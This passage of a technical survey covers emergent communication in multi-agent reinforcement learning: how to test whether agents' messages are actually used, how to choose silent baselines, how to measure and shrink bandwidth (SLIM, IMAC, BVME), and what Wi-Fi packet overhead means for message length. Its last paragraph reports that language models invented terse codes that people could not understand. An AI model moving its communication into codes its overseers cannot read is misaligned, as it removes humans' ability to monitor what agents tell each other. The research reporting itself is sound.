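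In *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025), agents that share no parameters learn messages as part of inferring the state of the world, independently of reward. This method did better than treating messages as actions, even when the sender gained nothing by being informative. The tests used agents with differing interests, so they do not show how much a fully cooperative team would gain from it.

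## How to tell whether a message is used

Agents trained by any of these methods will send something, but the receivers may take no notice of it. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, therefore separate two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it sees or does. With $\bar m$, $\bar o$ and $\bar a$ for its messages, observations and actions over an episode, and $\not\perp$ for "depends on", the condition is

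$$\bar m \not\perp \bar o \quad \text{or} \quad \bar m \not\perp \bar a.$$

An agent shows positive listening if at least one message $m$ makes it behave differently from how it behaves on receiving a blank message $\mathbf 0$:

$$\lVert \pi(o,\mathbf 0) - \pi(o,m)\rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where the distance is between the courses of events that the receiver's policy would lead to. Nearly every trained network meets both conditions to some tiny degree, so in practice the question is how strongly.

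A sender can transmit an informative message that the receiver ignores. In the toy case from the first section, a sender saw which of two situations held and transmitted one bit. Suppose that the receiver can now see the situation too, and that both agents choose the right action from what they see. The bit still matches the situation perfectly, and it predicts the receiver's action perfectly because both depend on the situation. A log of messages and actions would therefore suggest that the agents communicate well, even though flipping the bit in transit would not change the receiver's action.

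### Matrix games in which nobody listened

Lowe and colleagues found trained agents in a similar situation. Two agents played a game in which each had a table giving its reward for every pair of actions, and both agents saw both tables. One sent a symbol, the other replied with a symbol, and then they acted simultaneously. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents' interests only partly coincided, and they learned from reward alone.

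When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents learned no code. When each round had new random payoffs, several common measures suggested that they had. The main one was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}.$$

The score is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action. Random messages scored at most 0.016, and the agents' own messages scored between 0.20 and 0.54. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it, so no message could help that agent.

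| How the agents trained | Speaker consistency (2 / 4 / 8 actions) | Average reward (2 / 4 / 8 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.20 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 1.43 / 1.63 / 1.12 |
| With scrambled messages | 0.20 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 1.42 / 1.60 / 1.13 |
| With no training of the message output | 0.17 / 0.43 / 0.69 | 1.39 / 1.65 / 1.07 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 / 0.12 / 0.02 | 1.41 / 1.58 / 1.12 |

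Scrambling changed neither the speaker consistency nor the reward by more than the margin of error. The last two rows show where the apparent code came from. The network can pick good actions only if its last hidden layer sorts situations by the action they call for. The message output reads from that same layer, so even untrained message weights produce symbols that correlate with actions. The effect almost vanished when separate networks produced the actions and the messages. The messages were also redundant, since a second network predicted an agent's action about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

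Like speaker consistency, other evidence about the sender's behavior was misleading about whether the messages were used. The learned messages scored higher than random ones on context independence, which measures how consistently symbols match concepts, and they were less varied. A plot of the learned policies also showed one agent clearly announcing its next move.

Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other's action. It at least involves the receiver, but it can miss real listening. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other always makes the best reply. If payoffs are random, each of the two actions is the best reply to a given announcement half the time, so the measure comes out to zero. The earlier toy case suggests that a positive value isn't sufficient evidence of listening either, although Lowe and colleagues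 count it as such, because the measure there would be a full bit with no listening.

These were tiny games between partly selfish agents, and Lowe and colleagues do not say the failure is frequent. But they expect it can happen wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design. DIAL's agents, for example, produce both from one network.

### Changing the message and watching the receiver

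A more reliable test intervenes. For the causal influence of communication, the experimenter holds the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, feeds in each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. Averaged over test games, the measure is

$$CIC = \mathbb E_o\left[\sum_{m,a} p(m)\,\pi(a\mid o,m)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid o,m)}{\sum_{m'}p(m')\,\pi(a\mid o,m')}\right],$$

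where $p(m)$ is the sender's probability of choosing $m$. Because the observation stays fixed, a shared view of the situation can no longer create the appearance of influence. In the matrix games, the average exceeded its lowest possible value by 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and less than 0.001 with eight. (The published figures start from the logarithm of the number of symbols instead of zero, so this subtracts it.)

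The formula covers only the receiver's next action. A message that matters ten steps later needs longer test runs, with a sample of messages in place of all of them. Influence may also do harm. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MUTE*, give the example of an agent that already knows the best action until a misleading message talks it into a worse one. They measure what a message is worth by comparing the team's estimated return with and without it:

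$$\Delta Q_i = Q(\tau, a_i, a_{-i}) - Q(\tau, a_i, \tilde a_{-i}),$$

where $a_{-i}$ are the actions teammates choose after receiving agent $i$'s message, and $\tilde a_{-i}$ are those they choose without it. This is only as good as the learned $Q$, and two messages with identical content can both appear worthless, since either one can go missing without loss.

A simpler and more common test is to cut or scramble a trained team's channel. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to reach two different goals on a small grid while exchanging one bit per step. One agent moved up 13.5% of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.5% after a 1, which Hill and colleagues took as evidence that messages influenced actions. But both agents could see the whole grid, so this may be the toy case again. With every message set to 0, success fell from 89.4%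 to 88.6%. Distinguishing a gap that small from chance would take roughly 12,000 test episodes in each condition. When the agents could see only three squares away, success fell from 31.9% to 30.3%, so the channel still helped little. In Yoshida and Taniguchi's tasks, by contrast, both random and blank messages clearly lowered performance.

A fall in performance can also mislead. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network that has never received an all-zero message may fail on one simply because it is unfamiliar. One precaution is to substitute messages that look normal. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), on agents that plan paths around one another, shuffles real messages among the agents. In another of its tests, each agent kept revising its plan, but its neighbours kept receiving the first draft. Performance fell about as far as when they received no plan, so the receivers were relying on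 the revisions.

Lowe and colleagues recommend training a second team from scratch without a channel. But a channel also adds network capacity, which might help learning even if the agents don't communicate, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) point out in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. Training with scrambled messages, as in the table above, avoids this problem because the network stays the same size.

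### Comparing with a team that never talks

Cutting the channel shows whether a trained team relies on its messages, but only a comparison with a well-trained silent team can show whether the task requires them. A team can rely on messages that the task doesn't require. On Corridor, a difficult StarCraft map, Zuo and colleagues trained a team with unlimited messages and then taught it to drop those of little value. It ended up sending about 1% of them and winning 73% of its battles. The team still relied on the messages it sent. When Zuo and colleagues deleted messages at rates from 10% to 100%, the area under the win-rate curve was 0.30, whereas a team unaffected by the losses would have scored about 0.7. Yet MAPPO, a standard method without messages, won 77% of its battles.

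MAPPO needed four million training steps to reach that level. After two million it won only 42%, and a comparison at that point would have made communication look like a large advantage. A silent team therefore needs as much training and tuning as the communicating team. Otherwise it can be a misleadingly weak baseline, like the silent lever-pullers in the CommNet experiment, who did worse than chance.

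It also helps to know how much agents could gain from communicating. *HiComm* compares its results with a floor, agents that see only their own surroundings, and a ceiling, agents that receive everyone's observations. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, giving the full state to QMIX, another method without communication, raised its scores in three comparisons from 61.7 to 64.8, from 48.4 to 56.4 and from 34.8 to 40.1. The first comparison leaves little room for messages to help. Agents trained with the full state do not always reach the true ceiling. In a football game, the communicating team did better than QMIX with the full state.

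The silent baseline matters most for claims of robustness. If a policy gives the same action probabilities whatever message arrives, its return is the same at every level of noise, and its robustness looks perfect. Weak listening produces a milder version of this. Suppose a silent team scores 60, and a communicating team scores 62 over a clean channel and 61 over a noisy one. The communicating team has lost less than 2% of its score but half of what the channel was giving it. A fairer measure is the share of the gain that survives,

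$$\frac{J_{\text{noisy}} - J_{\text{silent}}}{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{silent}}},$$

where each $J$ is an average return. If the denominator is near zero, the experiment can say nothing about robust communication.

Tung, Kobus and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Communications*, discuss an earlier experiment in which two agents had to step onto a goal square at the same moment while communicating over a noisy channel. They state that agents trained independently, with no communication, would earn a higher return than the earlier scheme, but they do not show the calculation. For their own main experiment, they chose a task in which the agent that moves can see nothing and depends on a guide.

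### Do the usual benchmarks need communication?

Whether agents need to use messages often depends on a setting that the benchmark's name does not reveal. In Traffic Junction, the crossing task from the CommNet experiments, that setting is how far each car can see. According to *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023), communication is helpful but unnecessary when cars have limited vision, and the models without communication in the CommNet experiments did complete most episodes without a collision. When cars cannot see one another at all, messages are necessary according to *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022). Canesse and colleagues use this version.

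Predator–prey games vary in the same way. *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication* says that its version can be solved without messages, since predators can search until they find the prey. In the version that Pina and colleagues used, silent agents solved the task when the penalty for a lone capture attempt was 0.50, but not when it was 0.75. Li and colleagues made messages useful by hiding the predators from one another. With every discrete code they tried, these predators did much better than they did in silence, but no better than silent predators that could see their teammates.

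In StarCraft tasks, each agent controls one unit in a battle. Many of the original maps could be solved by policies that ignored their observations and used only the time step (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025, *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*). *SMACv2* (2022) introduced random starting positions and teams to prevent this. In one of its variants, the teammates of the first agent to spot an enemy can see that enemy only with probability $p$. Teams without communication came close to solving several scenarios at $p=1$ but struggled to achieve even modest results at $p=0$, so messages that share sightings could improve performance when $p$ is low. Teams did about as badly at $p=0.5$ as at $p=0$, which suggests that a channel that delivers half of the sightings may help very little.

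More recent results on StarCraft are mixed. Pina and colleagues found that communication made little difference on one map and more on harder ones. Zuo and colleagues report that methods without communication do better with random starts and teams than they do elsewhere, which reduces the advantage of communicating. In one ten-against-ten battle, a team that sent 2% of its messages won 55% of the time, while a team that sent all of them won 49%.

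Other tasks do show a clear benefit from communication. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), silent agents did worst on all five tasks. In one of these, each agent's destination was known only to its partner, so agents could hardly succeed without communicating. In Hallway, where agents must arrive at a goal at the same moment, Zuo and colleagues found that only two methods always won. Both used messages, though one had learned to do without 99% of its messages.

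In the broadest audit, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained standard methods on 37 scenarios. Agents with memory reliably outperformed agents without it in only 16 (43%), including all twelve StarCraft-style maps but none of the sixteen kitchens in the cooking game Overcooked. If an agent's current view is enough to act on, a message about something hidden has less to add. But the test is indirect, because a teammate may see something the agent could not get from its own memory.

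Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's private information helps to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and view already predict. The estimate exceeded its chance level in 70% of scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent with no channel chooses its actions using only its own history and view, so the quantity would be zero if the histories were exact and the estimation perfect. Without a channel, a positive value comes from approximations in the estimate and does not measure how useful a message would be.

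### Codes that strangers cannot read

Teams that don't communicate often do well because agents that train together can settle on conventions. In a 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues rewarded four agents for predicting one another's next actions. Agents that received no observations scored about 9, compared with nearly 10 for agents with observations and memory. They had learned fixed habits that suited each other. When unfamiliar partners with fixed routines replaced two of the four agents, scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every kind of agent.

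A learned code is a convention that agents trained separately may not share. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) tested this with a teacher and a student who share five symbols. Both see the same three objects, one at a time, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the three objects again and sends one more symbol, from which the student must name the object. Each agent trained by playing both roles with itself, and learned to do this perfectly. Paired with agents from other training runs, it was right 39% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. There are $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ ways to give three objects different symbols, and each agent had settled on its own during training, so it had no reason to pay attention to the first three symbols.

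Cope and Schoots address this by making a fixed code useless during training. In channel permutation, the channel randomly relabels the five symbols at the start of each episode and keeps the new labels until the episode ends. A student can no longer succeed by memorising a code, so it has to learn each episode's code from the three examples. Accuracy with strangers rose to 96%. In message mutation, the channel replaces individual symbols at random, and the teacher must notice what the student received and adapt. With a 30% chance of replacement, accuracy with strangers was 98%. When the channel replaced every symbol, accuracy fell to 49%, because the teacher never learned to give different objects different symbols.

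Permutation took longer to train and needed more adjustment to get working. Mutation needed extra training objectives that identify which part of the episode is the lesson, which a designer may not be able to do in a less tidy task. Both methods also use part of the message to establish the code. In this game, three of the teacher's four symbols serve that purpose and only one carries new information for the student. That is a large overhead on a narrow channel unless the agents go on to work together for some time.

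## Limited bandwidth: measuring and shrinking the message

Whether a learned message is short depends on what one counts. Papers on learned communication use "bandwidth" for at least four quantities.

- Numbers per step is the length of the vector an agent sends. *SANEmerg* (2026), a method for networks of AI agents, sets a maximum length for each link.
- Bits per step is the number of binary digits. In one model that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent sends $M$ symbols per step from a fixed alphabet. If the alphabet is 0 and 1, the bandwidth is $M$ bits.
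- Entropy is the average number of bits that the best possible code would need, given how often the agent sends each message.
- Time on the air is how long a transmission occupies the radio channel, including everything the radio adds to the message.

If an agent sends message $m$ with probability $p(m)$, the entropy of its messages is $H(M) = -\sum_m p(m)\log_2 p(m)$. If a robot reports "waiting" and "moving" equally often, its reports have an entropy of 1 bit per step. If it reports "waiting" nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits because the reports are more predictable. Storing each report in 32 bits instead of one does not change the entropy. Entropy is only an upper limit on how much information a message carries about what the sender observes, since random symbols have high entropy but carry no such information.

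These measures can rank two methods differently. Suppose robot A sends one 32-bit number that takes only two values, equally often, and robot B sends eight one-bit flags, each independently on half the time.

| | Numbers per step | Bits per step | Entropy | Time on an 802.11b Wi-Fi link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 32 | 1 bit | 265 µs |
| Robot B | 8 | 8 | 8 bits | 263 µs |

Robot A sends one eighth as many numbers as robot B, and its messages have one eighth the entropy, but they use four times as many bits. The two robots' transmission times differ by less than 1%, because fixed overhead takes up nearly all of that time.

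Other papers count whole messages. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (2026) allows each of two navigating agents a fixed number of messages per episode. Each message is a vector of 512 numbers, but a shorter vector would count the same toward the limit.

### One budget for different methods

In May 2026, Canesse and colleagues proposed a budget $\beta$ for comparing methods that use a channel in different ways:

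$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the share of the team that an agent sends messages to, $k$ is the number of message rounds per time step, and $d$ is how many numbers each message contains. In a team of twenty, an agent that sends eight numbers to ten members in each of two rounds delivers 160 numbers, counting each recipient separately. Dividing by the team size gives 8, the same as $0.5 \times 2 \times 8$.

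At $\beta = 8$, SLIM, which Canesse and colleagues designed, can send messages of eight numbers ($1 \times 1 \times 8$) because it sends to the whole team once per step. CommFormer, a transformer-based method, uses two rounds, so its messages can contain only four numbers if everyone sends to everyone ($1 \times 2 \times 4$). A sparse version that sends to half the team can use eight ($0.5 \times 2 \times 8$). At $\beta = 1$, the dense version has no result because its messages would have to contain half a number.

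The budget counts deliveries rather than radio airtime. One broadcast takes the same time whether two teammates need it or twenty, so a smaller $\sigma$ may not reduce airtime. But a second round always needs a second transmission, so at $\beta = 8$ sparse CommFormer transmits twice as often as SLIM, with messages of the same length.

### Why a shorter message can weaken the policy

In CommNet, an agent broadcasts the same hidden-state vector that its own policy uses. If that vector is cut from 64 numbers to four, teammates receive less information, and the agent must fit everything it knows about its own surroundings into four numbers. Canesse and colleagues call this a double penalty. A drop in performance at low bandwidth may therefore come from a weaker policy as well as from poorer communication.

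SLIM (Subdivided Lightweight Inter-agent Messaging) gives the message a path of its own:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation into an internal vector $\tilde o$.
2. A second encoder compresses $\tilde o$ into a message $m$ of $d$ numbers, which the agent broadcasts.
3. An attention network combines the messages the agent has received into a summary $\tilde m$.
4. The policy chooses an action from both vectors, $a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o, \tilde m)$.

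Only the message $m$ crosses the channel. The networks in the experiments had a hidden size of 128, but a designer can cut the message to one number without shrinking $\tilde o$. TarMAC already had a separate message path, but its messages affect actions one step late unless the agents add another round of communication.

Each agent in SLIM also caches every message since the start of the episode, labelled with its sender and time step. The attention network reads the whole cache, so an agent can reuse an old report without a teammate resending it. This helps in a predator–prey game whose prey stays still, because a square that a teammate found empty ten steps ago is still empty. Canesse and colleagues switch the cache off in tasks where the agents' current observations together determine the state.

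SLIM and the methods compared with it were trained at seven budgets, doubling from $\beta = 1$ to $\beta = 64$, with four random seeds each, for about 600 training runs in total. The results at the largest budget are below. IC3Net is based on CommNet, and its agents can choose to stay silent, though they rarely did in these tasks.

| Task at $\beta = 64$ | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
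|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey, easy (steps; lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator–prey, medium (steps) | 24.8 | 20.1 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Traffic junction, easy (success) | 31% | 86% | 66% | 85% | 99% |
| Traffic junction, medium (success) | 77% | 81% | 71% | 96% | 97% |
| Navigation to separate goals (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

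Some of the gaps may have little to do with communication. CommNet succeeded far less often at the easy junction than at the medium one, which suggests it trained badly there. Canesse and colleagues also tuned SLIM's training settings but used the published settings for most of the other methods.

SLIM's performance fell little as the budget shrank. When $\beta$ went from 64 to 8, the number of steps its predators needed rose from 4.97 to 5.01 in the easy game and from 12.6 to 13.1 in the medium one. At the junctions, its performance dropped slightly under the tightest budgets. CommFormer got much worse as the budget tightened, and CommNet and IC3Net either did poorly throughout or collapsed. TarMAC followed the same pattern except in Navigation, where it was steadier. In a separate Navigation test with twenty agents, SLIM scored 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02.

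The comparison doesn't include a team without communication, so it can't show how much of the benefit of communicating survives the bandwidth limits. The traffic results are still persuasive because the cars in that task depend on messages. Predators can search alone, so a flat curve in their game could partly reflect how well SLIM preserves each agent's own observations.

The cache helped in both tasks that needed memory. At $\beta = 8$, the predators took 5.22 and 14.3 steps without it. In SHAPES, where agents on an image look for shapes of different colours, removing the cache lowered the average reward from −0.039 to −0.059. The cache did not help predators at the smallest budgets. Canesse and colleagues suspect that such a small message cannot distinguish what an agent saw, when, and who reported it.

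They also note that $\beta$ leaves out packet headers, the rounding of numbers to bits, delay, routing, loss and contention. The cache takes more memory as an episode gets longer. They did not combine SLIM with methods that limit the information in a message, though they expect such methods to complement it.

### A price on information

The best-known of those methods is IMAC (Informative Multi-Agent Communication), from Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*. Its argument begins with a physical channel. A noiseless channel that spans $B$ hertz and has $K$ distinguishable signal levels carries at most $2B\log_2 K$ bits per second. Suppose an agent sends $n$ messages per second, each containing $d$ numbers, and rounds every number to steps of size $\Delta$. If $H(m)$ is the entropy of the message before rounding, the rounded message has an entropy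 of about $H(m) - d\log_2\Delta$ bits. The channel can carry $n$ of these per second only if

$$H(m) \le \frac{2B\log_2 K}{n} + d\log_2 \Delta.$$

A channel with 1,000 hertz of bandwidth and two signal levels carries 2,000 bits per second. An agent that sends 100 messages per second has 20 bits for each, enough for four five-bit numbers. To send longer messages, it has to send them less often.

IMAC turns this limit into a training objective. Let $X$ stand for everything the sender knows when it composes message $M$. The mutual information $I(X;M)$ measures how much the message reveals about $X$, and training subtracts a charge for it from the expected return:

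$$J = \mathbb E[Q] - \lambda\, I(X;M).$$

The price $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. If it is zero, information is free. If it is very high, the best policy is to send the same thing whatever happens. In between, a detail is worth including only if it raises the return by more than it costs. This is the information-bottleneck principle. (Wang and colleagues write the price as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the budget above.)

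The mutual information is hard to calculate directly. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between two distributions. One is $\mu(m \mid x)$, the messages the sender might send in situation $x$. The other is $p(m)$, its messages across all situations, and computing that would require averaging over everything the agent could ever see. IMAC replaces $p$ with a fixed bell curve $z$, called the prior, and uses

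$$\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\mu(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,z)\big] = I(X;M) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,z) \;\ge\; I(X;M).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the penalty never underestimates the information in the agent's messages. It is exact if the messages overall follow the prior.

In practice, the sender's network outputs a centre $c$ and a spread $s$ for each number in the message, and the agent draws the number from that bell curve. If the prior has centre 0 and spread $s_0$, the charge for one number is

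$$\tfrac12\left(\frac{s^2 + c^2}{s_0^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{s_0^2}{s^2}\right).$$

A number drawn with $c = 0$ and $s = s_0$ counts as zero information, because it has the same distribution whatever the agent sees. With $s_0 = 1$, a number with centre 2 and spread 0.5 counts as 2.32 nats, or 3.3 bits. At $\lambda = 0.1$, sending it is worthwhile only if it raises the expected return by at least 0.23.

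The channel limits the entropy of messages, but this objective penalizes the information they carry about $X$. A message full of random noise has high entropy but no information about $X$. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that messages come to follow the prior, so that the variance of the prior determines their entropy. After training, an extra layer reduces the messages' variance to within the limit.

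IMAC was tested on navigation with up to ten agents, a predator–prey game and two StarCraft maps. In navigation, it learned faster than TarMAC and two other methods for limited bandwidth. In the predator–prey game, predators trained by each of five methods played against prey trained by each of the same five. IMAC predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. Against the fifth, TarMAC predators scored 32.5 and IMAC predators scored 22.7.

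IMAC did not always cope better with a tighter limit than MADDPG, a standard actor-critic method to which Wang and colleagues added messages, although the paper's summary is that it did. In one test, they trained IMAC predators with a message variance of 10 and then squeezed it to 1. Against MADDPG prey with squeezed messages, these predators scored 26.7 and squeezed MADDPG predators scored 18.0. Against IMAC prey with unsqueezed messages, the IMAC predators scored only 9.7 and the MADDPG predators 22.4. These scores may mostly reflect how well receivers cope with unfamiliar values, because shrinking the variance of a real number removes no information until the number is rounded.

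Moderate compression worked best, because too much removed useful details and too little slowed training. In navigation, a prior with a variance of 1 beat both smaller and larger variances, and an intermediate value of $\lambda$ also worked best.

### Fewer numbers, trained with noise

*Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same penalty in BVME, a method built for graph networks. The paper measures bandwidth as the ratio $r$ of message length to observation length. For an observation of 100 numbers, $r = 0.05$ allows a message of five.

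Duan and colleagues first cut $r$ from 0.30 to 0.05 in two existing methods, and both won fewer StarCraft battles. The drop was larger for GACG, which learns a sparse graph of who talks to whom, than for DICG, in which every agent hears all the others. They attribute this to each link mattering more in a sparse graph.

BVME adds random messages and the KL penalty to GACG. The table compares its win rates on two StarCraft maps, averaged over five runs, with those of plain GACG using much longer messages.

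| Map | GACG, $r = 0.30$ | BVME, $r = 0.10$ | BVME, $r = 0.075$ | BVME, $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 86.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 91.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 78.8% | 78.3% | 80.2% | 84.1% |

The shortest messages, with 83% fewer numbers, did best on both maps. A long vector can hold anything a short one can, so the gain must come from easier training. Duan and colleagues think the penalty filters out irrelevant detail. When GACG was also limited to $r = 0.05$, BVME's final win rates on these maps were 5–10% higher. BVME helped DICG much less, making no difference on 3s5z and adding two percentage points on 8m_vs_9m. At intermediate ratios ($r$ of about 0.125 to 0.15), plain GACG learned slightly better on 8m_vs_9m.

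BVME depends on giving the receiver the noisy number during training. In a variant that kept the penalty but passed on only the centre $c$, the win rate fell from 88% to 82% on one map and from 80% to 72% on the other. The sender may have avoided the penalty by moving all its centres close to zero. This keeps the penalty close to zero, and without noise the receiver can still tell 0.001 from 0.002. DIAL's agents packed extra detail into real numbers in much the same way when they trained without noise. Duan and colleagues explain instead that the variant can avoid the penalty by shrinking the spread to zero, but this is less likely because, by the formula above, the penalty grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

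The penalty depends only on $c/s_0$ and $s/s_0$, so a sender could shrink its centre and spread along with the prior and incur the same penalty for the same information. A narrower prior therefore does not limit information by itself, contrary to what the paper suggests. The prior constrains BVME because Duan and colleagues also stop the spread from falling below 0.01, close to the values of $s_0$ they tried. Changing $\lambda$ and $s_0$ moved the win rate on 8m_vs_9m between 78% and 88%, a range as large as the method's advantage over GACG.

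After training, agents send the centre $c$ at full precision and without noise, so the penalty never shortens the transmission. All the savings in the table come from the vector length the designer chose, and the penalty helps the agents learn to use the short vector well. For the penalty to save bits too, the agents would have to round $c$ about as coarsely as the noise had blurred it, which Duan and colleagues did not test. *Learning what to say and how precisely* comes closer because its agents also learn the rounding.

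### When reward leaves the message empty

Penalising agents for the information they send can also do harm, because agents that learn from reward often start by sending too little. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, trained a speaker network that receives examples of a rule for changing a coloured grid. The speaker sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, so a message can carry at most 40 bits. An executor network receives only the symbols and a new grid, and must apply the rule. The main test used three-step rules that never occurred in training.

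When the speaker learned from reward alone, with all the training rules mixed together, it sent nearly the same message whatever it saw, so the executor had no reason to use it and solved only 2.3% of the new rules. Capone added a term that favours messages that depend on what the speaker sees, the opposite of IMAC's penalty, and the figure rose to 15.0%. Starting with simple rules and adding harder ones later worked about as well (15.8%). A speaker that received gradients from the executor avoided this problem and reached 18–19% in either case.

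Eight symbols were enough for this task. The gradient-trained code did as well as a channel that carried unrestricted real-valued vectors, both at about 19%, but only when the speaker first learned to interpret the grids separately. When the speaker had to learn to interpret them through the symbols too, the results were 7.7% when trained with gradients and 1.7% when trained with reward.

A wider channel did not help the reward-trained speaker either. In a further test with 239 kinds of rule, it used about 50 different messages, which need less than six of the 40 bits available. With sixteen symbols instead of eight, it used 63 messages, and they identified the rule about as reliably (10% of the time, compared with 9%). For agents that learn from reward, it may be safer to let a code form before penalizing its use of bandwidth.

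### What a shorter message saves on Wi-Fi

The longest message in the SLIM experiments is sixty-four 32-bit numbers, or 256 bytes. Sending a single number instead cuts the message to 4 bytes, a 98% reduction. It cuts radio time by a smaller percentage, because every packet also needs a silent gap before it, a preamble that lets receivers lock on to the signal, and a header with addresses.

*Applying Stochastic Network Calculus to 802.11 Backlog and Delay Analysis* (2010) gives typical figures for 802.11b, an early Wi-Fi standard. The gap lasts 50 microseconds. The preamble and physical header take 192, a figure that *Fairness issues in a chain of IEEE 802.11 stations* (2011) confirms. The address header has 28 bytes and travels with the data at 11 megabits per second. A broadcast with $P$ bytes of data therefore takes

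$$T = 50 + 192 + \frac{8\,(28 + P)}{11}\ \text{µs},$$

which comes to 449 microseconds for 64 numbers and 265 for one. Cutting the data by 98% saves 41% of the time. If the packet goes to a single receiver, that receiver sends back an acknowledgement, which adds 314 microseconds in both cases and reduces the saving to 24%.

The same calculation works for other kinds of Wi-Fi. For 802.11ac, a much faster standard, *Coupled IEEE 802.11ac and TCP Goodput improvement using Aggregation and Reverse Direction* (2018) assumes a preamble of 48 microseconds and a data rate of 1,300 megabits per second. The rule in *Improving the Performance of OFDMA-based Wi-Fi Network with Hybrid Medium Access Control* (2023) gives a gap of 34 microseconds before sending. For 802.11p, which connects vehicles, *A Methodology for Abstracting the Physical Layer of Direct V2X Communications Technologies* (2022) gives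 a preamble of 40 microseconds, followed by data in blocks of 8 microseconds. The table assumes 48 bits per block and a 28-byte address header throughout.

| Link | 64 numbers | One number | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 802.11b, broadcast | 449 µs | 265 µs | 41% |
| 802.11b, acknowledged | 763 µs | 579 µs | 24% |
| 802.11ac, acknowledged | 128 µs | 126 µs | 1% |
| 802.11p, broadcast (without the gap) | 424 µs | 88 µs | 79% |

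Wi-Fi devices usually also wait a random time before sending, which lowers all four percentages. Shortening messages saves the most time on slow links with short preambles, and almost none on fast links, where the data takes up little of the sending time. Newer standards can even be slower for tiny packets. *Deployment of Polar Codes for Mission-Critical Machine-Type Communication Over Wireless Networks* (2021) found that newer standards take longer than the older 802.11a and 802.11g to send 100 bits, despite using much wider channels.

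Packet overhead can also reverse a ranking of methods by $\beta$. A method that broadcasts one number in each of two rounds uses a budget of 2, and a method that broadcasts 64 numbers once uses 64. On 802.11b, the two short packets take 531 microseconds and the long one takes 449.

Message length matters little for a small team. If five robots each broadcast once every 50 milliseconds over 802.11b, 64-number messages keep the channel busy 4.5% of the time, and one-number messages 2.7%. With 100 robots, the figures are 90% and 53%, not counting collisions or random waits. A team that large may be able to use the channel only if its messages are short.

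### Shorter messages between language models

Teams of language models already share a language, but their messages tend to be too long. Message length is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, because each token takes computation to write and read.

*Optima* (2024) was an early attempt to train such teams both to succeed and to use fewer tokens. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a penalty for coordination to train a team of planners, writers and reviewers. On 150 writing tasks, the team took 8.3 turns on average and scored 98.7% for structure and style, compared with 10.6 turns and 96.1% without the penalty. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) applied a penalty to messages in image-identification games, after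 which models communicated more and more efficiently with people over time.

A token count for one message can be misleading, because a short request may lead to a round of clarification, as *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) points out. Messages can also be shortened without training. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) replaced free-form messages with a format based on actions and states, which cut token use by 38.7% on average while performance held steady or improved. A learned scheme should do better than this to justify the training.

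Some models have learned to communicate without words. Capone had two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, play the grid game. When the models were trained on reward alone, their messages became uninformative in all eight runs, even when the simple rules came first. With the added information term, seven of eight trained versions had an informative code. They solved 6–8% of the new rules, compared with 1.3% for a control.

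Stronger language models can invent a code without training. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models had to treat an imaginary alien while every character they sent used up time. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 developed terse codes that people could not understand when they had a budget of 150 characters per round and could confer between rounds. They kept to English when the budget was 2,000 characters. Two weaker open models never developed a code, though weaker models could learn an existing one by watching others use it.

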